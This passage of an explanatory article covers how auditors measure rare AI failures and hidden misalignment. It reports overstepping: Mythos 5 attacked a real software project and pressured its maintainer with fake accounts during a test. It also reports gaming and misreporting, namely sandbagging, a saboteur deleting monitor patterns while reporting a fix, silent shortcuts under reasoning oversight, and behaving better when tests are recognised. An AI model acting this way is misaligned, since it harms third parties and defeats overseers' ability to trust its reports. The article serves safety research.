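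Researchers have since found ways to measure rare failures with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing that testing a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

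Researchers can reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in ten in the altered version. Because the alteration made the answer 1,000 times more likely, each appearance counts as 0.001 of a failure. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered version will contain the answer, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or the correct one in 10,000. In experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

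Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Auditors who test only one wording can therefore badly misjudge the risk from another.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of severe behaviour from a model's answers alone, with as few as 200 evaluations. They keep the prompts that produced the worst behaviour, search for similar prompts that produce worse, and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps the worst tenth, the final group represents one prompt in 10,000. So far they have measured only excessively long and repetitive answers, whose severity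 is easy to score. Their prompts also come from an artificial distribution, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. This approach is harder to apply to sabotage, because a model may not show a mild version of it first.

### When the tests don't match real use

The 3/n bound applies only to the kinds of situations the auditor samples. Suppose the tests leave out 1% of real uses, and the model fails in a tenth of those. The overall failure rate is then at least one in 1,000, more than three times the bound from 10,000 clean tests. Running more of the same tests would lower the bound, but the actual failure rate would stay the same.

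The bound can also fail if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. If s is the chance that a test reveals a failure that would have happened in real use, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, it fails only 1% as often in tests as in use, so s is 0.01. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound then rises from 300,000 failures in a billion uses to 30 million. If nobody knows s, the tests give no upper bound.

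In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Shown one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest in each company's family did best. The scores depended partly on who generated the real conversations, and questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked poorly on another.

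A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or act differently as a result. Evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had little effect on open models' answers. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

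*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. More realistic tests can help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built test runs that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. But even realistic tests may miss sabotage because, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has pointed out, a model might attempt it only when confident of success.

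### The July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

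During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They replayed the episode without internet access and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Auditors therefore have to watch what a model does, because they can't rely on asking it what would be wrong.

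Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a tempting target outside the task:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
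| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had zero failures, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack in an easier setting. Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that the attack would be wrong, but its results don't rule out occasional failures. If each model had about 300 runs, as the 0.3% figure suggests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and with only 100 distinct scenarios it could be nearer 3%.

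Models' ability to recognize tests weakens the evidence further. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with real targets. But believing that targets are simulated doesn't safely excuse bad behaviour, because Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

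### How AI helps auditors

AI can do much of the work of testing. In the 100 challenges, an automated pipeline wrote the scenarios and Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations. AI can also read the results. After three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic used AI to help search about 141,000 transcripts. This first search left out some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, a person would need about 75 years of full-time work to review them. The search found no other case as serious.

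An AI reviewer can miss failures, which lowers s in the formula above. If it misses half of them at random, the bound doubles, and running twice as many tests brings it back down. Misses that follow a pattern are worse, because if a reviewer accepts the same faulty justification every time, more tests won't reveal the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

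Auditors also have less reason than attackers to keep their methods secret. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists free tools for running tests, following what an agent did, and ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. The institute has also run joint evaluations with its American counterpart. If ten groups each ran 10,000 independent tests of the same model and found no failures, pooling their results would lower the upper bound from 300,000 failures in a billion uses to 30,000.

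Publishing the tests themselves is riskier, because developers may train later models on text that describes them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that models may behave more safely in tests because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being tested. Auditors can share their tools and results but keep some tests private, then compare how a model behaves on the public and private ones. If it does much better on the public tests, they shouldn't count those towards n.

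## Do audits find hidden misalignment, and does training remove it?

Even if tests can't prove that a model is safe, researchers can measure how often auditors find a problem planted in one. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and auditors who don't know what it is investigate. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The difference in access probably mattered, though one failed team is weak evidence.

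### Automated auditors

A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent that could start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, read its internal activity and search its training data. It found the model's hidden goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess.

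When Bricken and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance, would produce at least one success 43% of the time, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling sometimes missed a correct answer. Access to the model's internal activity and training data was again key to winning. Bricken and colleagues had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

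Of two other agents, one held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The other wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had already named, and in 88% of runs its test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. Checking for a known problem seems much easier than searching for an unknown one.

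Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. One correct guess counted as a success, which makes the test easier than a real audit, although a stronger agent would probably do better.

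| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that gets the model to continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A second AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

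The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Each uses another AI to write many varied prompts and returns all the results. When the agent had to apply the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it seldom used them. The second tool helped the agent investigate the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. When asked to write a user's message, these models often wrote one from someone who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated users from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs for two versions of the model, but rarely did so with chat alone.

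Tools for reading a model's internal activity helped with some models and hurt with others. The honesty tool hurt the most because the altered models often confessed to problems they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real hidden problem would resemble, and this affects how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has one. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden problem and audits never raise a false alarm. If an audit finds 58% of problems, a model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of having one. If it finds 22%, the chance is 8%, only slightly lower than the 10% before the audit.

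Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in 2025, uses one AI model to invent a scenario and play everyone and everything in it except the model under test, and another to score the result, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, Petri's results helped the agent spot models that gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the results). But they distracted it from models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer chances for serious sabotage, so they are a poor guide to everyday habits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios.

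When Anthropic researchers gave the auditing model real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems, its tests scored 32.8% for realism, up from 4.6%. The rate at which models cheated in the tests didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring about cheating, but 32.8% may still be too low to fool a model that is looking for signs of a test.

### Catching a saboteur

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and monitor other AI agents, so a model that sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lighter version of the company's usual audit would detect such a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked in one scenario to repair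 a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and reported that the service was fixed.

Anthropic's version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was one. The automated report alone exposed only one of them. As with software, triage lost problems that the search had found. The report's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the other two saboteurs' behaviour, but the overall summary omitted it and the average scores hid it among many minor faults. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

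The test was easier than a real audit in that the saboteurs did not try to hide, but harder in that the harmless versions misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless versions had behaved as well as those Claude models.

### Models that hide what they can do

Hidden ability is harder to detect, because a model that does badly on a test may simply be weak. Developers test models for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards they need, so a model that deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", could get too few. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a UK AISI experiment, one team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide some of their ability. The auditors had 160 person-hours to investigate without changing the models, then another 80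 in which they could also train the models.

| Model | Hid its ability? | Auditors' confidence that it did, before they could train it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors estimated the probability that each model was hiding its ability. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a model that was hiding its ability and at most 50% for one that wasn't. The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than they would have averaged by guessing. In the first phase, they suspected every harmless model and recommended only Cedar for release. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors may have overstated their confidence, but that wouldn't explain why they suspected the wrong models.

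The auditors caught Cedar because they were allowed to train the models. Its scores jumped after training on a single correct answer. The auditors ran out of time to do the same for Yew, or for Oak on the hacking test where it was underperforming, but later analysis suggests they would probably have judged both correctly if they had. Some harmless models also improved after the same training, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

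But developers may not need the proof. Training on one correct example restored full performance in every model that had hidden its ability, so developers can train all models this way before a dangerous-ability test without first deciding which are hiding something. Memory-safe languages offer a similar benefit in software, since they prevent a class of bugs without anyone having to find each one. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a planted weakness may be easier to restore than models that underperform without having been made to. Training on examples from other kinds of test didn't work, so developers need correct answers to the right kind of task.

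### From finding to fixing

People who find software flaws often have to wait for someone else to fix them, but an AI developer can retrain its own model, and AI may soon do much of the retraining work too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked on ten known types of failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. It searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on smaller models and revised them. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raises a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the gap.

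Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Its best methods also worked on tests it had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap on average. Methods from six experienced researchers closed 20%, but the researchers had no chance to test and revise them. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap with about 2,000 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

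These effects are large, but auditors already knew how to measure the failures. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks, and it measured only some of the abilities that the new training might have damaged. Claude, which was meant to repair cheating in other systems, also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of these attempts.

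The results on unseen tests show that training on some examples of bad behaviour can also reduce it in situations that nobody tested, whereas a software patch corrects only one mistake. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 kinds of situation and auditors find 30. Fixing only those 30 would leave 70. If retraining on the 30 also corrects 80% of the rest, only 14 remain.

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users, though nobody had trained them to do so. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked there: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting, so that it doesn't learn to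 associate cheating with wider bad conduct. When UK AISI repeated the experiment with open models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes misbehaved more widely. It is therefore hard to know how well these remedies would work elsewhere.

### When training removes only the sign

In the same Anthropic experiment, ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the models behave well in chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. An auditor who used only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed. AI-written patches can fail in much the same way, by stopping a reported crash without removing its cause.

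Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a clearer case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Google analysed an existing training run in which the grader could see this reasoning, to estimate what happens when training also puts pressure on it. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its answers associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

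If the 26% increase fairly reflects how many more shortcuts the model took, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The model didn't mention about 11 of the first 100, compared with 46 of the 126. A monitor that counted only mentioned shortcuts would therefore have recorded a fall from about 89 to 80, even though the model was taking more of them.

This was one small run, and Google didn't use it to build any released model. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused it to stop discussing them in the first run. Google isn't the only developer to have had this problem. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covers reasoning exposed to grading, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

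In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed that a weaker model could detect cheating by reading a stronger model's reasoning. Light training against this monitor made models behave better, but heavier training taught them to keep cheating without revealing it. UK AISI saw a related effect from a common training setting unrelated to monitoring, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original version. Models trained with this setting cheated while their written reasoning described honest attempts at the task.

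To learn whether training removed a behaviour, auditors therefore have to measure the behaviour itself, with evidence not used in the training. Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it examined the model's answers as well as its reasoning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is less of an improvement if the tests rely on what the models write instead of catching silent cheating.

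Developers could also remove the cause of misalignment. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If a faulty grader rewards cheating, correcting the grader should work better than training the model afterwards to stop cheating.

### A flaw has a place, a tendency has a rate

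The repair fraction, which counts fixed flaws, doesn't carry over well to misaligned behaviour. Programmers can point to the line of code that contains a flaw and correct it, but misaligned behaviour is usually a matter of degree. The same tendency can appear in thousands of situations, with a different probability in each, and no single part of the model contains it. It makes more sense to measure how often the behaviour occurs before and after training. If retraining cuts a failure from one use in 1,000 to one in a million, that failure becomes 1,000 times rarer, but it will still happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

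Results from auditing games may overstate how well audits work in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with narrow training, which tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A problem that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find.

### Who is looking for the failure?

Most people who use a model aren't trying to make it misbehave. If it fails in one use in a billion, a company that uses it a million times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Rarity gives much less protection in software, because an attacker who knows the one input in a billion that triggers a flaw can send it every time. Auditors who care about accidents can therefore accept missing some very rare failures, which a software defender can't. This no longer holds when people search for prompts that make a model help with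 a crime, because their search is similar to an attacker's search for software flaws.

Auditors also lose their advantage if the model chooses when to misbehave. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro took shortcuts depended partly on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. If a model cheats less when it expects someone to notice, an audit will understate its cheating. This doesn't show that the model plans to deceive its auditors. A model with such a plan would be a true opponent in a weakest-link contest. We can't tell from Anthropic's saboteur models how an audit would cope with that, because nobody trained them to hide.

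Auditors can still do things to such a model that software defenders can't do to criminals. They can restore it to an earlier state, put it in the same situation 1,000 times with small changes, examine its internal activity and retrain it.

### How much harm does one failure do?

Most reported misbehaviour by AI agents does far less damage than the total loss in a weakest-link contest. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints from users. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17% as costly to fix, and 3.4% (121 cases) as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and users may not post about small problems or notice subtle ones, so these percentages can't be taken as rates for ordinary use.

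Anthropic describes a well-known case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, an open-source charting library, rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. The attack harmed one person, and people could see what had happened and respond. For failures like this, an audit that finds 80% of the problems prevents much of the harm, just as patching most flaws helps an organisation that can recover from a break-in.

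Some failures would be much harder to recover from. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon could do irreversible damage in one conversation. Sabotage of AI research could also be hard to undo, because a model might weaken the tests or training data for the next model, which developers would then rely on to audit later ones. For these failures, auditors need nearly complete coverage or other safeguards that work when an audit misses something.

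### Fixing every copy at once

Auditors have their clearest advantage once a fix is ready. Operators often take weeks to install a software patch, and some never do, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all users in a day. The company can also suspend the model while it works on the problem.

If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can release a better version but can't recall the old one, and people who want the bad behaviour can keep using it. Even when the model runs on the company's own servers, customers may stay on an old version because their products depend on how it behaves.

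Central control also means that a mistake in retraining can reach all users at once. Every copy of a model has the same tendencies, just as 1,000 servers running the same version of PHP have the same flaws. A developer can reduce the risk of a faulty update by releasing it to a small share of users first and returning to the old version if problems appear, although a rare failure may not show up in the trial.

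### Confirming a problem and confirming a fix

Software researchers can usually confirm a flaw by running an input that triggers it. A suspicious transcript is harder to interpret, because the model may have been confused or may have thought the scenario was a game. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, one harmless model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor had to decide whether this was sabotage. In UK AISI's game, all three harmless models initially looked guilty. A developer that acted on such findings could delay or retrain good models while releasing a bad one.

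Confirming a fix is even harder. Retraining changes billions of numbers, and nobody can read those changes the way a maintainer reads a ten-line patch. Maintainers can also prove that some programs meet their specifications, but there is no exact specification of good behaviour to check a model against. The auditor has to test the model again, with all the limits of testing, and retraining may have taught it to do better on those tests in particular.

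Audits also go out of date quickly. Fixes to a program usually last because a new version keeps most of the old code, but a new model may share little with the last one, and further training can change even the same model in unexpected ways. In the simulated hacking challenges, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in most runs, while Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never did. The change was an improvement, but an auditor who had studied only Mythos 5 couldn't have predicted it.
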